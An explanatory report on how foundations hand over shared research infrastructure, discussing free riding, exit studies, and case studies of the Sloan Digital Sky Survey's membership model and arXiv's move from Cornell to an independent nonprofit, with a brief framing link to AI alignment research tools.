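# How foundations hand over the science infrastructure they started, and what this means for AI alignment

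## What it means for a foundation to leave a shared research facility

Private foundations often pay to start things that many scientists use, such as telescope surveys, databases, software, and preprint servers, the websites where researchers post papers before journals review them. Building one takes a few years and a few large grants, but running it takes staff, computers and repairs for as long as anyone uses it. Most foundations do not want to pay for this indefinitely, so at some point the last grant runs out and a facility that still works needs another source of funding. The same thing can happen to the shared tools and datasets of AI alignment research, which studies whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them.

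Sometimes nobody finds the money to keep a facility running. *Disappearing repositories* (2023), a study of online archives for research data, found that 6.2% of the archives listed in the registry re3data had closed. Their median age at closing was 12 years, long enough for other people to have come to rely on them.

### Terms

Shared research infrastructure means a facility, dataset, service or tool that many research groups use and that costs money every year to keep running. This recurring cost covers staff, computing and maintenance, but not the initial cost of building the infrastructure. An exit is the end of a foundation's regular funding for a project, whether or not anyone takes over. If a named body, the successor, takes over the funding, the management or both, the exit is also a handoff.

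A foundation can hand over a facility's funding, management and legal ownership separately. One body may pay the bills, another may hire the staff and set the priorities, and a third may hold the name, the contracts and the rights to the data. The legal owner is often the host institution, meaning the university or laboratory that houses the project and employs its people. *Sustaining Scholarly Infrastructures through Collective Action* (Neylon, 2017) reports that 27 research funders belonged to the consortium that paid for Europe PubMed Central, a free database of biomedical papers, while the European Bioinformatics Institute managed it. One of those funders could leave without any change in who runs the servers. A project can also move to a new owner with a new board while the old foundation keeps paying for nearly everything, so readers can't tell from an announcement of "a new home" whether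 the funding has changed.

### Where the bill can go

There are four main routes, and a fifth arrangement that mixes them.

The institutions that use a facility can form a consortium and pay membership fees, with or without privileges in return. For example, publishers pay to join Crossref and can then register permanent identifiers for their papers, while everybody else gets the resulting catalogue free.

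A government agency or an intergovernmental body can cover the cost from its own budget, as the US National Library of Medicine does for GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences. Public budgets are far larger than foundations', but officials act slowly and legislators can change their minds.

Under absorption, the host institution takes the facility into its own budget and structure. This needs no new legal body, and the staff may hardly notice the change. But the facility then competes with the host's other priorities, and most of the people who benefit from it may work elsewhere.

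With an endowment, the founder hands over enough capital for the yearly return to cover the recurring costs indefinitely. This takes many times the yearly cost, but it lets the founder leave completely.

Finally, a project can be an independent nonprofit, either from the start or after separating from its host, and raise money from several of these sources at once. No single funder can then close the facility by leaving, but someone on the staff will always have to raise money. ORCID, which gives each researcher a unique identifying number, began mostly on publishers' money and added research funders over several years.

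### Why the users do not simply pay

It seems natural to charge a facility's users, since they benefit from it. Suppose a facility costs $2 million a year to run and 50 institutions each gain $100,000 a year from it, or $5 million in total. If they split the cost evenly, each pays $40,000 and ends up $60,000 ahead.

A library director deciding whether to send her $40,000 does best by leaving the cost to others, which economists call free riding. If the other 49 libraries pay and she does not, the facility is 2% short and will almost certainly stay open. Even if the service shrank in proportion to its budget, her researchers would lose only $2,000 of benefit. If hardly anyone else pays, the facility closes whatever she does, and she loses any money she sent. The other 49 directors can reason the same way, and if they all act on it, a facility worth $5 million a year closes because its members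 did not pay $2 million. Members can also leave gradually. As they do, each remaining library's share rises, and once fewer than 20 are left, each pays more than the $100,000 it gains.

There is one situation in which she should pay: when her contribution decides whether the facility survives. Then refusing saves $40,000 and loses $100,000.

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described three ways that large groups manage to provide things everyone can use, and Neylon applied his account to research infrastructure. The first is compulsion, as with a tax. Research funders do something similar when they take the cost of a database out of their grant budgets before scientists can apply for the money. The second is to give contributors a benefit that non-payers don't get and to produce the free good as a by-product, as Crossref does. The third is to reduce the number of parties who have to agree.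 If four large universities in the example received half of the total benefit, or $625,000 each, they could pay $500,000 each and still come out ahead, even if the other 46 paid nothing.

Shared infrastructure seems to be much easier to establish when few parties are involved. Between five and nine companies dominate scholarly publishing, and a small group of publishers was able to set up Crossref more or less by deciding to. ORCID grew more slowly. Universities may have had the most to gain from it, but there are thousands of them, and they joined mainly after national bodies coordinated the effort.

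Neylon therefore makes what he calls an initial suggestion that membership fees will work only where members get something others do not. The logic is strong, but the evidence is seven cases he picked to illustrate the theory. All seven were still running when he wrote, so they cannot show how often the same models fail.

### The founder who might come back

Users have less reason to pay if they think the founding foundation will cover a shortfall. The director in the example had a good reason to pay only when her $40,000 would decide the matter. Even then, refusing becomes the better bet once she puts the chance of the founder stepping in above 60%, because her expected loss is then less than 40% of $100,000, and so less than the $40,000 she saves. If the founder does cover the shortfall, every other director will learn from it too, and next year's appeal for fees will go worse.

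A founder can say that it will not rescue the project, but people have reason to doubt this. The founder built the facility because it thought the facility was valuable, and closing it would waste the money already spent. The more successful the facility is, the more reason people have to doubt the founder. Neylon judges the Worldwide Protein Data Bank, the global archive of the structures of biological molecules, too crucial to fail, and people would hardly believe a founder who threatened to abandon something that important.

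Repeated renewals do similar damage unintentionally. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation began funding nuclear security work with an exploratory grant in 2007, then extended it into a seven-year, $24.7 million initiative. *Exit Strategies* (The Foundation Review, 2017), written by two Hewlett staff members and two outside evaluators, describes how grantees, co-funders and Hewlett's staff became unsure when the money would stop, and how disappointed people were when the exit took shape. These were policy grants and involved no shared facility, but a facility's users would also find it hard to believe an end date that had moved before.

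The best example from science of a funder leaving involves a public agency. The US National Science Foundation paid for The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), a plant genetics database that was free to all, then reduced its support in steps and ended it. TAIR switched to metered access. Light users could still read some pages free each month (75 when Neylon wrote), while heavy users had to subscribe, and companies paid more than universities. TAIR's staff reported that its core users largely accepted this and that use did not fall much. Neylon attributes this partly to the crisis itself, which made the loss of funding the community's own problem. That is plausible, but TAIR also began limiting access for non-payers at the same time, and its users were an unusually close-knit group of specialists, so this one case does not show how much each factor mattered. The change made the database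 less open and gave its managers a business reason to put subscribers first.

Without a crisis, a founder can still publish the date it will leave and keep to it. It can also support an assurance contract, under which no pledge falls due unless the total reaches a target. With 50 pledges of $40,000 and a target of $2 million, every pledge is needed, which restores the director's reason to pay. But a single refusal would then make the plan fail, so a real contract would need some slack, which would make free riding possible again.

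It also helps if a foundation speaks plainly about future funding. In *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017), an interviewee from the C. S. Mott Foundation says that when grantees ask about future money, a foundation may answer "yes", "no" or "we don't know", but should never create false hope with a "maybe". The interviewee meant this as a kindness to grantees, but it also helps a facility that is looking for new payers, because a "maybe" gives them a reason to wait.

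### Whether to leave at all

The best-known argument for leaving comes from Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University. In a 2019 interview with Charles Keidan for Alliance magazine, he said that big philanthropy is an exercise of private power that a democracy has to justify. He argued that discovery can justify it, because foundations can make long bets that governments avoid and then present the successful ones to the public, which decides whether to pay for them at scale. Philanthropists therefore "always have to seek an exit strategy". His favourite example is Andrew Carnegie, who paid to start public libraries but did not offer to support them for ever; when they proved popular, public funding took over. He has also cited the American 911 emergency number as an example. In a talk in 2019, he named the effects of artificial intelligence as a field where philanthropists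 could make such bets, according to the Center for Critical Democracy Studies' *Rob Reich on Making Philanthropy Work for Democracy*.

The obvious objection is that government may not provide the money. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Whither Big Philanthropy*, Eric Nee summarised Reich's views and expected some foundation leaders to reply that government has stopped scaling programmes up and that foundations have to do it instead.

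Even a willing government may change what it takes over. In The Foundation Review, Colin Knox and Padraic Quirk studied how Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that was spending all its money before closing, moved three programmes into Northern Ireland's public services. These were early help for families, dementia care, and shared classes for Catholic and Protestant schools. Atlantic put in about $28 million of the $75.5 million total. Charities that had run the earlier versions complained of slow procurement, a loss of commitment and missing content, and one feared that the gains in dementia care would be lost once Atlantic's money ended. Officials disagreed, and said that the new projects drew on existing practice and improved it. Knox and Quirk thought it reasonable for departments to promote their own ideas in the family programme, since Atlantic was paying only about a third of its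 cost. Few of the critics could suggest a better approach. The interviews took place early, so they record people's impressions of the handover more than its results.

Reich's argument also applies less well to a research facility than to a library. Carnegie's libraries stood in towns, which could tax the people who borrowed the books, but no single government can tax all the users of a database spread across forty countries. Reich argues in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* that foundations should run experiments "over a long time horizon", which leaves room for a founder to pay for decades before handing anything over.

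A simpler reason to leave is that the foundation could spend the money on something else. A foundation that has $10 million a year for science, and every second year starts a facility costing $2 million a year, will commit its whole budget within a decade if it never leaves one. After that, it can only maintain existing facilities. But in the earlier example, each dollar of running cost produced $2.50 of benefit. If no successor appears and that facility closes, the foundation's next project has to produce more than $2.50 per dollar for the exit to have been worthwhile, and nobody knows the return on a new project in advance.

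One reason for a foundation to stay is that maintenance is valuable but hard to fund. Infrastructure tends to attract attention only when it breaks, and Neylon observes that middle-sized facilities, too big for one department to run as a sideline and too small for a treaty organisation, often depend on one grant after another. If the founder is the only funder who understands what the facility does, people inside the foundation may see leaving as fresh thinking when everyone else would see it as a loss.

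But a foundation that stays makes a promise it may be unable to keep. Boards change, trustees die and markets fall, and a facility with a single funder has no protection when that happens. As explained above, staying also keeps other funders away, including governments. Horvath, in *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies*, distinguishes philanthropy that adds to what the state provides, through experiments the state later adopts, from philanthropy that sets itself up as an alternative to the state. His chapter quotes a warning from Marcia McNutt, then editor-in-chief of the journal *Science*, that politicians could come to treat private money as a replacement for federal research funds, although it is much too small to replace them.

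There are good arguments for both leaving and staying, and the choice depends largely on whether the foundation has a successor. If it does, the case for leaving is strong, and delay mostly encourages people to keep waiting. Without a successor, leaving means closing the facility, and the foundation should weigh the decision as a closure.

### What studies of exits have found

Research on foundation exits is thin, and most of it consists of asking foundation staff how things went.

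*Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) compares foundations' and nonprofits' accounts of how foundations leave. In mid-2018, Behrens and Gordillo sent online surveys to 134 foundations and 273 nonprofits, all members of Independent Sector, an American membership body. Seventeen foundations and 26 nonprofits completed them, a response rate of 10.6%, and six respondents gave interviews. The two groups' accounts differed widely. Foundations mostly said they gave two to three years' notice, while nonprofits more often reported a year or less. Some 64% of the foundations said they had helped grantees build up their organisations before leaving, but only 6% of the nonprofits said they had received such help. Nearly 90% of the foundations with a formal exit plan said grantees had contributed to it, but no nonprofit recalled being asked to contribute.

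Foundations may be flattering themselves, but the researchers could not match each nonprofit with the foundation that had left it, so the two groups' answers describe different relationships. Nonprofits with a grievance may also have been keener to reply, as may foundations that were proud of their planning. The reports of harm deserve more weight, since nonprofits know their own budgets. Nearly 80% of nonprofits said the exit had hurt their work, and more than 60% cut or ended programmes, although most had said they did not depend on the funder.

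In the survey, foundations and grantees both said the hardest funding to replace was general operating support, which pays for salaries and upkeep and isn't tied to a project. A facility's recurring costs largely require this kind of funding. Only one of the 14 foundations (7%) had created an endowment as it left. Five foundations helped grantees look for new money. Four of them introduced grantees to other foundations, two suggested a government source and one helped with earned income. Two of the foundations interviewed said the search was difficult and did not always succeed.

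Cao Yu and colleagues studied foundation exits for The California Endowment, which wanted advice on ending a ten-year programme of community health and policy work. They reviewed the literature and, between November 2015 and January 2016, interviewed 30 leaders from 17 foundations. The leaders advised planning the exit at the start, talking about it constantly, and agreeing early with grantees on what should outlast the money. They also warned that grantees and programme staff both tend to describe progress favourably to keep the support coming, so a foundation needs independent evidence before it decides that a project can stand alone. This warning applies well beyond community work. Only a few of the leaders had seen such an exit completed, so their advice was mostly considered opinion, with little evidence about which exits had lasted.

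*Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* (Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 47 people with experience at 36 foundations that fund ocean conservation, and on a workshop that tested the findings with 41 participants, most of them the same people. It sorts exits by cause. An embedded exit is planned from the beginning, as with a fixed-term grant. An organic exit develops along the way, when a board changes its priorities or a new funder arrives. A forced exit has a cause outside the foundation's control, such as a market crash or the death of a trustee, and everyone who had been through one described it as painful. Some funders with fixed-term grants did not think of the end of a grant as an exit. A foundation that thinks this way about its grant to a research facility may not look for a successor.

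The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*, a short guide for its staff, sorts departures by how much damage they could do. An "end" is for networks, infrastructure or projects that can lose the money without catastrophic disruption, and staff usually give about a year's warning. An "exit" takes two or three years and needs a plan to limit harm to grantees. A "legacy" phase lasts two to five years and can include investment in infrastructure that others will build on. By this test, a foundation should never use an "end" for a shared facility with no successor in sight, and a year's notice would be too short.

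In the more recent *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?*, Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2026) recommend a shorter exit than earlier advice did, with funders reducing their payments over at least a year wherever possible. They also concede that no funder can guarantee what will survive after it leaves.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns science facilities. The funding areas in the 2019 survey include education, health and the arts but not scientific research, and the California interviews dealt with neighbourhoods and policy campaigns. This gap matters because leaving a shared facility is very different from leaving a charity, where the foundation has to warn only its grantees and knows who they are. A database's grantee may be a team of ten at one university, while the people who stand to lose are thousands of researchers who never had a contract with the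 foundation and whom no survey of grantees would reach. *Disappearing repositories* counts closures among research archives but does not establish which pressures caused them, so it cannot show how often a foundation's departure was the cause.

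## Membership fees for early data: the Sloan Digital Sky Survey

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) has mapped stars and galaxies since 2000, mainly with a 2.5-metre telescope at Apache Point Observatory in New Mexico. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has helped pay for it since 1992, but most of the money now comes from universities and research institutes that buy memberships. Their astronomers can use new observations straight away, and everyone else gets them free a year or two later. In July, SDSS's *Mapping Monsters* (2026) announced the twentieth public data release.

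The Astrophysical Research Consortium (ARC), a nonprofit whose members are a small group of American universities, runs the survey. It controls the telescope, appoints the director and signs the contracts with the institutions that join. Because ARC has managed every phase, the survey has needed new funding but never a new legal entity to run it.

### Who has paid for each phase

SDSS has no permanent income. ARC plans it in phases of three to six years, each with its own budget, director and members, and must raise new money for each one. *The Sloan Digital Sky Survey as an Archetypal Mid-Scale Program*, by Blanton, Anderson and colleagues, puts Sloan's share at around 25% throughout. Michael Blanton directed the fourth phase, and the paper was advice to a panel that sets priorities for American astronomy, so he and his colleagues had reason to present their funding model as a success. The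 Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Taking to the Stars* gives a similar range of 20 to 25%, and it quotes Evan Michelson, the Sloan programme director who oversaw the grants.

| Phase | Observing | Sloan's main grants | Total cost or funds raised | Sloan's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2000–2005 | $8 million at the start | $25 million (first request) | 32% of the request |
| II | 2005–2008 | – | – | 20–25% |
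| III | 2008–2014 | – | $45.8 million | 20–25% |
| IV | 2014–2020 | $10 million | – | about 25% |
| V | 2020–2027 (expected) | $16 million, later $22 million | $60 million (early estimate) | 27%, later 37% of the estimate |

Sloan's share of the first phase was outside the usual range. According to the Science Philanthropy Alliance, Sloan contributed $8 million of the $25 million the astronomers needed, or 32%. The telescope took longer and cost more than planned, so Sloan's share of the final cost may have been lower, depending on what it added later.

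A federal award record on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a total of $45.76 million for the third phase, a quarter of which would be about $11 million. The Sloan Foundation (2012) gave $10 million to the fourth phase. Inside Philanthropy's *In a New Golden Age of Astronomy, Millions to Map the Universe* reported a $16 million grant towards the fifth phase's estimated cost of $60 million.

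Membership fees replaced most of the survey's federal funding. In the first phase, federal grants and institutions each paid roughly 37% of the total, and the Sloan Foundation paid the rest. By the fourth, more than sixty institutions were paying about 70%, and the federal share had fallen to around 4%. The survey's managers had not wanted this. When they began building the fourth phase in 2012, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was not accepting unsolicited proposals for projects of that size, and it later turned them down in two rounds of a new programme. It also rejected the fifth phase once before awarding it $4.15 million in 2020, according to Grantome. Sloan kept paying its quarter while the federal money shrank. If it had left at the same time, the members would have had to cover nearly everything.

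Sloan's limit is less firm than a percentage suggests. The fifth phase was still short of money in 2019. Under the Astrophysical Research Consortium's *Principles of Operation for SDSS-V*, a serious shortfall would first shorten the survey from five years to four, and the shortest acceptable length was three and a half. In 2022 Sloan gave another $6 million. The Sloan Foundation (2022) said this would let the survey complete its five-year plan, finish its new instruments and extend observing to 2026–2027. The extension presumably raised the total cost too, so 37% probably overstates Sloan's final share.

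Still, a founder that covers a shortfall gives users a reason to hold back next time. The fifth phase's members had less room to do so because they had already signed contracts for several years of payments. But a university deciding whether to join the next phase has no such contract and can look up what happened in 2022.

### How many members the fifth phase needed

A full membership in the fifth phase costs $1.15 million. At that price, a $60 million survey would need about 52 full memberships, or about 38 if Sloan's original $16 million left only $44 million to raise. These counts exclude public grants and work that members do in place of cash.

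Sloan's first grant therefore took the place of membership fees from about 14 universities, and the extra $6 million took the place of fees from another five. It is hard to say whether ARC could have found that many more members. The fourth phase attracted more than sixty institutions, but an institution can buy a fraction of a membership, so there were fewer full fees than institutions.

### What the next phase charges, and why

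The fifth phase should finish in 2027. SDSS's *The After Sloan-V (AS5) Survey Executive Summary* (2026) describes a successor that would use telescopes in both hemispheres, with most of the hardware already in place. In SDSS's *After Sloan-V (AS5) Joining Document*, the project's steering committee proposed membership terms for ARC's board to approve. Most of the terms follow those of earlier phases.

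A full membership costs $1.25 million and covers every long-term scientist at the institution, along with their postdocs and students, so a university has no reason to ration access among its staff. Smaller institutions can buy slots for $250,000 each. A slot is assigned to named people, usually one staff scientist, one postdoc and the students they supervise. A person counts as belonging to an institution only if it pays at least half of their salary, which stops one university from buying a membership and sharing it with its neighbours.

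Members can pay in instalments, but the published schedule appears to contain a mistake. It lists a first payment of $262,000 and five annual payments of $247,000, which come to almost $1.5 million. With four annual payments, the total would be exactly $1.25 million.

The seed-money discount encourages universities to pay before observing starts, when ARC has to fund new instruments and software. A cautious university would otherwise wait to see whether the project goes ahead. Each dollar paid before 15 August 2026 earned 60 cents of extra credit, so a full membership cost $781,250 in advance. The bonus is now 30 cents, which makes the price $961,538 until 15 February 2027.

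A university that waits pays $1.25 million if the survey goes ahead and nothing if it does not. One that prepaid by August paid $781,250 either way. Ignoring interest, prepaying by August had a lower expected cost unless the chance of cancellation was above 37.5%, even with no refund. At the current prepayment price, the threshold is about 23%. The discount is expensive for the survey, since three members who prepaid by August brought in less than two who pay the full price.

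Keith Hawkins, the director of After Sloan-V, wrote in a letter SDSS published that early support from institutions would also help in talks with funding agencies and foundations, as it had in earlier phases. He asked prospective full members for at least $50,000 by August. If ARC cancels the project before observing starts, it will pay the outstanding bills and return what is left in proportion to the cash each member contributed. This gives members less protection than an assurance contract would, but it lets ARC spend the money in the meantime.

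SDSS has also offered new members a discount on its fifth phase, which is about to end. An institution that joins the fifth phase and the next one together pays $450,000 for the fifth instead of $1.15 million. Early access is worth less now because most of the fifth phase's data is already in. The survey also gains a member that is already working with its data when the next phase begins.

An institution's voting power depends only loosely on how much it pays. Each full member has one vote on the council that advises ARC's board, and so does each institution that buys at least three slots, for $750,000 or more. Smaller institutions can pool their slots and share a vote. Members therefore have some say over what the telescopes observe, but the richest departments cannot outvote the rest. The board, which represents only ARC's own universities, still makes the final decisions.

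A member could also take the first years of data and then stop paying. It would usually lose its rights to data taken after the missed payment was due. ARC can enforce this penalty without going to court, because it controls access to the data. But the penalty gets weaker towards the end. The last instalment is due on 31 October 2032 and observing should stop that December, so a member that skips it would lose about two months of data and save $247,000. By then, the main reasons to pay are the member's reputation and its hope of joining another phase.

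Waiving overheads lets the fees pay for more survey work. Much of the survey's money goes back to member universities, whose staff build instruments and write software. Universities normally add a percentage to outside grants for buildings and administration. At a rate of 50%, for example, a $1 million software job would cost the survey $1.5 million. ARC requires its members to waive this charge on survey work, except for operations at Apache Point, and calls the policy critical to winning support from agencies, foundations and institutions. The universities that do the work still have to pay for buildings and administration, so they contribute more than their fees.

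Members may pay with work instead of cash, but only if the director's budget already includes that work and they get approval in advance. Otherwise, members could claim credit for projects they were doing anyway.

### Whether Sloan has left

The Sloan Foundation has not publicly committed money to After Sloan-V, the survey's next phase. SDSS's *The After Sloan-V Project* invites institutions to join and mentions no foundation that has agreed to pay. The Sloan Foundation's *2025 Highlights* includes a long, admiring feature on the survey but no promise of further funding. In 2025 the foundation gave ARC $90,000 for planetarium shows about the fifth phase (Sloan Foundation, 2025).

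This is more striking because the foundation committed to the survey's fifth phase well in advance. The Sloan Foundation (2016) first paid $107,000 for a study of the survey's options, and its board approved the $16 million grant in October 2017, more than two years before observing was due to start. The After Sloan-V team hopes to begin observing in the first half of 2027. Sloan may be considering a proposal in private, or it may have decided to stop. Its new president, Stacie Bloom, may also have priorities of her own.

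Sloan has not said that it is leaving, so this is a capped share rather than an exit. For more than 30 years it has paid a limited part of the survey's cost while others paid the rest, and it has never handed its part to a successor. Sloan can afford this. Its main grants for the fifth phase average about $2 million a year over the decade from 2017, when it approved the first of them, while its grants for all purposes totalled $88.8 million in 2025.

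Funding a quarter of the budget has also given the Sloan Foundation considerable influence over the survey. The survey's leadership team at times included only one woman among more than twenty people. Outside reviewers had pointed out the imbalance by 2007, but Blanton and colleagues admit that SDSS did little about it until Sloan raised the matter in its 2012 review. The survey then began to advertise posts openly and set fixed terms for them. A foundation that stopped funding a project completely would lose this kind of influence.

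Sloan's name on the survey also makes it harder for the foundation to leave. The consortium's leaders named both the survey and its main telescope after the foundation early on, to recognize its support. Science Philanthropy Alliance reported that the name had made it harder to raise money from other philanthropists. Michelson advised any foundation that puts its name on a project to "be prepared to support the project for the long haul" or to accept that the project will be renamed when the foundation leaves.

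He gave no figures, but the warning is believable, partly because it does not flatter his employer. Another foundation would get little credit for supporting something called Sloan, and might reasonably assume that Sloan would pay. Universities and public agencies joined anyway, perhaps because they were buying data or supporting research and cared less about whose name was on the telescope. Other private foundations are the donors most likely to be put off and also the most natural replacements for Sloan, but the working title of the next phase still includes Sloan's name.

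### What the model depends on

The fees work because members get the data before others do. Around the time the third phase finished observing in 2014, members had written 145 papers from its data, and other researchers had written a few dozen. Some of the data was not yet public, which gave members the head start they were paying for. Over the survey's whole history, however, more than 80% of the publications use public data. A year's lead matters to an astronomer who wants to publish first, even though the data stays useful to everyone else for decades.

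Blanton and colleagues report that many members care more about shaping the survey's plans and joining a large group of collaborators than about getting early data, and that they would pay for those benefits alone. This is the managers' impression, and nobody has tested it by selling memberships without early access. The survey team estimates that membership costs about $10,000 a year per participant, a modest price for either benefit.

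Releasing the data to everyone takes perhaps 5 to 10% of the budget, and Blanton and colleagues argue that it brings in members, because outsiders get used to the data and then want it sooner. The preprint server arXiv, to which libraries pay voluntary dues, and Project Jupyter, to which companies pay them, can't offer early access in return, because arXiv's papers and Jupyter's open software are free to everyone immediately.

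The model also needs many institutions that can afford the fee. One full fee is about 2% of the fifth phase's estimated cost, so the survey can lose a member without much trouble. If only ten institutions had been interested, each would have had to pay $4.4 million to raise the same $44 million, and losing one would have been a crisis. A long list of members gives less protection if they are all universities, because a few bad years for research budgets would affect many of them at once.

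The survey also has to offer members something new every five years or so. Before each phase since the first, ARC has invited proposals from inside and outside the survey, and a committee has chosen among them. Blanton and colleagues write that these committees have always seriously considered closing the facility. Sloan then does its own review. For the fifth phase, the proposal ran to nearly 200 pages, and twelve outside experts sent more than 50 pages of comments. The process takes a lot of work, but it has kept the survey from repeating itself. When newer telescopes were about to surpass its camera, SDSS stopped taking images and concentrated on spectra, which split light into its colours and show what a star is made of and how it moves. It later added a telescope in Chile to cover the southern sky.

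Membership fees are harder to raise for old data, because nobody will pay for early access to data that is already public. So far, new phases have maintained the earlier data along with their own, and the Sloan Foundation (2017) gave a separate $731,000 to make the archive more sustainable. If a future phase attracts too few members, someone will have to pay for the archive without getting anything exclusive in return.

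## From university host to independent nonprofit: arXiv and bioRxiv

Unlike the Sloan survey, the preprint server arXiv has no early access to sell, and it doesn't charge readers or authors. It holds more than 3 million papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Cornell University hosted it for 25 years, with funding from voluntary library dues and the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that funds mathematics and basic science. On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent nonprofit. Two younger servers, bioRxiv for biology and medRxiv for medicine, had left their host laboratory in March 2025.

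A spin-out moves a project from its host into a separate legal body. In both the arXiv and bioRxiv spin-outs, the foundation that had supported the project continued to do so, and one of the foundation's people became chair of the new board.

### From a mailing list to library dues

In 1989 the string theorist Joanne Cohn began emailing unpublished papers to colleagues. By the summer of 1991 her list had become unwieldy, and someone at the Aspen Center for Physics asked why nobody had automated it. Paul Ginsparg of Los Alamos National Laboratory had written scripts to do so by the next day, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). The service ran on a computer under Ginsparg's desk. He brought it with him when he became a professor at Cornell in 2001, and the university library began hosting it.

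Authors were sending arXiv about 3,000 papers a month by then, and the number kept rising. In 2012 Cornell asked other institutions for voluntary payments to help cover the cost. The Cornell Daily Sun (2012) reported that Cornell sorted the top 200 institutions into three tiers by how many papers they downloaded and asked the heaviest users to pay most.

Under the plan for 2013 to 2017, members pledged to pay $1,500 to $3,000 a year for all five years. Cornell gave $75,000 a year in cash and absorbed the overheads. The Simons Foundation gave $50,000 a year and matched up to $300,000 of the fees. In The Scientist, Vence reported pledges from 174 institutions in 22 countries and a projected 2013 budget of $788,742. With its gift and match combined, Simons had offered to pay up to 44% of that budget. By arXiv's *2019 update* (2019), membership had grown to 231 institutions in 27 countries, Cornell's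 cash subsidy had risen to $170,000, and Simons's fixed gift had risen to $100,000.

In 2022 arXiv began basing fees on how many papers an institution's researchers post. According to its *Membership* page, the top 100 institutions pay $5,000 a year, the next 400 pay $2,500, and the rest pay $1,000. arXiv promised to hold these prices until 2024. Institutions that mostly read papers, or have little money, can choose to give less. "Champions" give $10,000 or more.

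### Why libraries pay for something free

arXiv had 278 member institutions in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*, even though voluntary dues for a free service should fail under the free-riding argument.

The most likely reason is that arXiv charges so little. Members paid $741,846 in fiscal 2023, an average of about $2,700 each. Full membership in the next Sloan survey costs 250 times arXiv's top standard fee. A librarian who refuses to pay saves little and may have to justify the decision to a physics department that uses arXiv every day.

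Matching probably helped too. Under the Simons offer, a $3,000 fee could bring arXiv $6,000, but the match was capped at $300,000 a year. At the prices of the time, the first 174 members owed between $261,000 and $522,000 before discounts, so some of their fees may not have been matched.

Members also get a few benefits, including a banner on the site that acknowledges their support to readers at their institution. Staff at member universities can serve on advisory councils, and arXiv's *2023 usage* page offers figures on each institution's submissions only to active members. A university probably wouldn't pay thousands of dollars for a banner, but these benefits help a librarian justify the expense to a budget committee.

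Consortia reduce the number of people arXiv has to persuade. A campaign with SCOSS, a coalition that raises money for open science services, brought in nearly 50 new institutions through ten consortia. Consortia also make the membership hard to count. In October 2025, arXiv's *Our Members* page listed eight consortia and about 225 separate institutions. That looks like a fall from 278, but the figures may not be comparable because the page names a German consortium without marking any institution as part of it.

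Nobody has measured which of these reasons matters most, but the change in 2022 suggests that how arXiv asks for money makes a difference. According to Infra Finder, a directory of research services, arXiv raised more than double the projected amount that fiscal year, and 64% of it came from the new membership programme. The following year, gifts and dues were 15% below budget.

### How far the dues fell short

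Membership fees were about 28% of arXiv's income in fiscal 2023, when research grants and Cornell's in-kind support are counted. They were 58.5% of gifts and dues alone.

Free riding explains only part of the gap. The standard fee is low enough that libraries are willing to pay it, but too low to cover arXiv's costs. If all of the top 500 institutions had paid it, arXiv would have collected $1.5 million a year, about 22% of what it spent in fiscal 2025.

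| arXiv's finances | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and membership fees | $1.27 million | $1.66 million |
| Sponsored funding, largely for set projects | $0.53 million | $3.67 million |
| Cornell's support in kind | $0.89 million | $0.82 million |
| Other income | – | $0.25 million |
| Total income | $2.69 million | $6.41 million |
| Expenses | $3.36 million | $6.71 million |
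| Deficit | $0.67 million | $0.30 million |

arXiv's expenses doubled in two years, while gifts and dues rose by 31%. Grants made up most of the difference. In 2023 Simons gave $5 million over three years to move arXiv to cloud computers and modernise its code. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave another $5 million over five years, much of which goes to Cornell computer scientists who build search tools. arXiv also announced $7 million more from NASA and Schmidt Sciences, a private science funder, again for set projects (reposted on drwebdomain.blog, 2025). These grants raised both income and spending, but did much less to cover the recurring cost of checking and publishing papers.

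arXiv ran a deficit of $297,370 in fiscal 2025. Cornell's New York City campus, Cornell Tech, had taken it over in 2019. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, told Physics Today (2026) that his campus had been covering arXiv's deficits and would not have the money to continue. He told Jones (2026) that reserves had covered some of them.

On top of the deficit, Cornell absorbed $819,246 of arXiv's overheads that year, which brought the university's total cost to about $1.1 million, or 17% of arXiv's expenses. arXiv would have needed about 450 new members paying $2,500 each to replace that through dues. The budget for fiscal 2026 projected a deficit of $465,000 and $1.9 million of overheads for Cornell to absorb, which together would be about double the earlier total.

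### Why arXiv left

Morrisett told Jones that people had been discussing independence for more than a decade, so the deficit probably explains the timing better than it explains the decision. Cornell began tightening its budget in 2025 while facing funding cuts and other pressure from the Trump administration.

He also argued that Cornell's name put donors off because some organisations, especially in Europe and Asia, were less willing to give money to an American university and trust it to spend the money on arXiv. The evidence for this is mixed. arXiv raised $17 million from Simons, the NSF, Schmidt Sciences and NASA while it belonged to Cornell, so the name did not deter these large American funders. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, is one of three donors to the new organisation, which fits his argument, but it is only one donor.

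Hiring was another problem. Universities don't usually pay what good software engineers can earn elsewhere, and Morrisett said that arXiv had to "pull strings" to get the ones it has. He also described universities as poorly set up to run a software service. The official announcement similarly promised advances that are "simply not possible within a university setting", according to Information Today Europe (2026). However, arXiv had begun its move to the cloud while still hosted by a university.

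Ginsparg's reason seems the strongest. A university exists mainly for its own students, staff and alumni, and most of arXiv's users are none of these. Morrisett said in a Cornell article, reposted by the Living Library, that he wanted support to last "well beyond a particular dean valuing it". A host can also close a project, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute. These arguments all come from people who took part in the decision, but Morrisett is easier to believe because he was describing the weakness of his own position.

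### Who controls and pays for the new arXiv

The Simons Foundation and Cornell are the legal founders of arXiv, Inc. According to arXiv's *Board of Directors* page, each appoints four of the eight directors, and the full board can add up to four more. The founders must give up their special powers by 31 July 2031.

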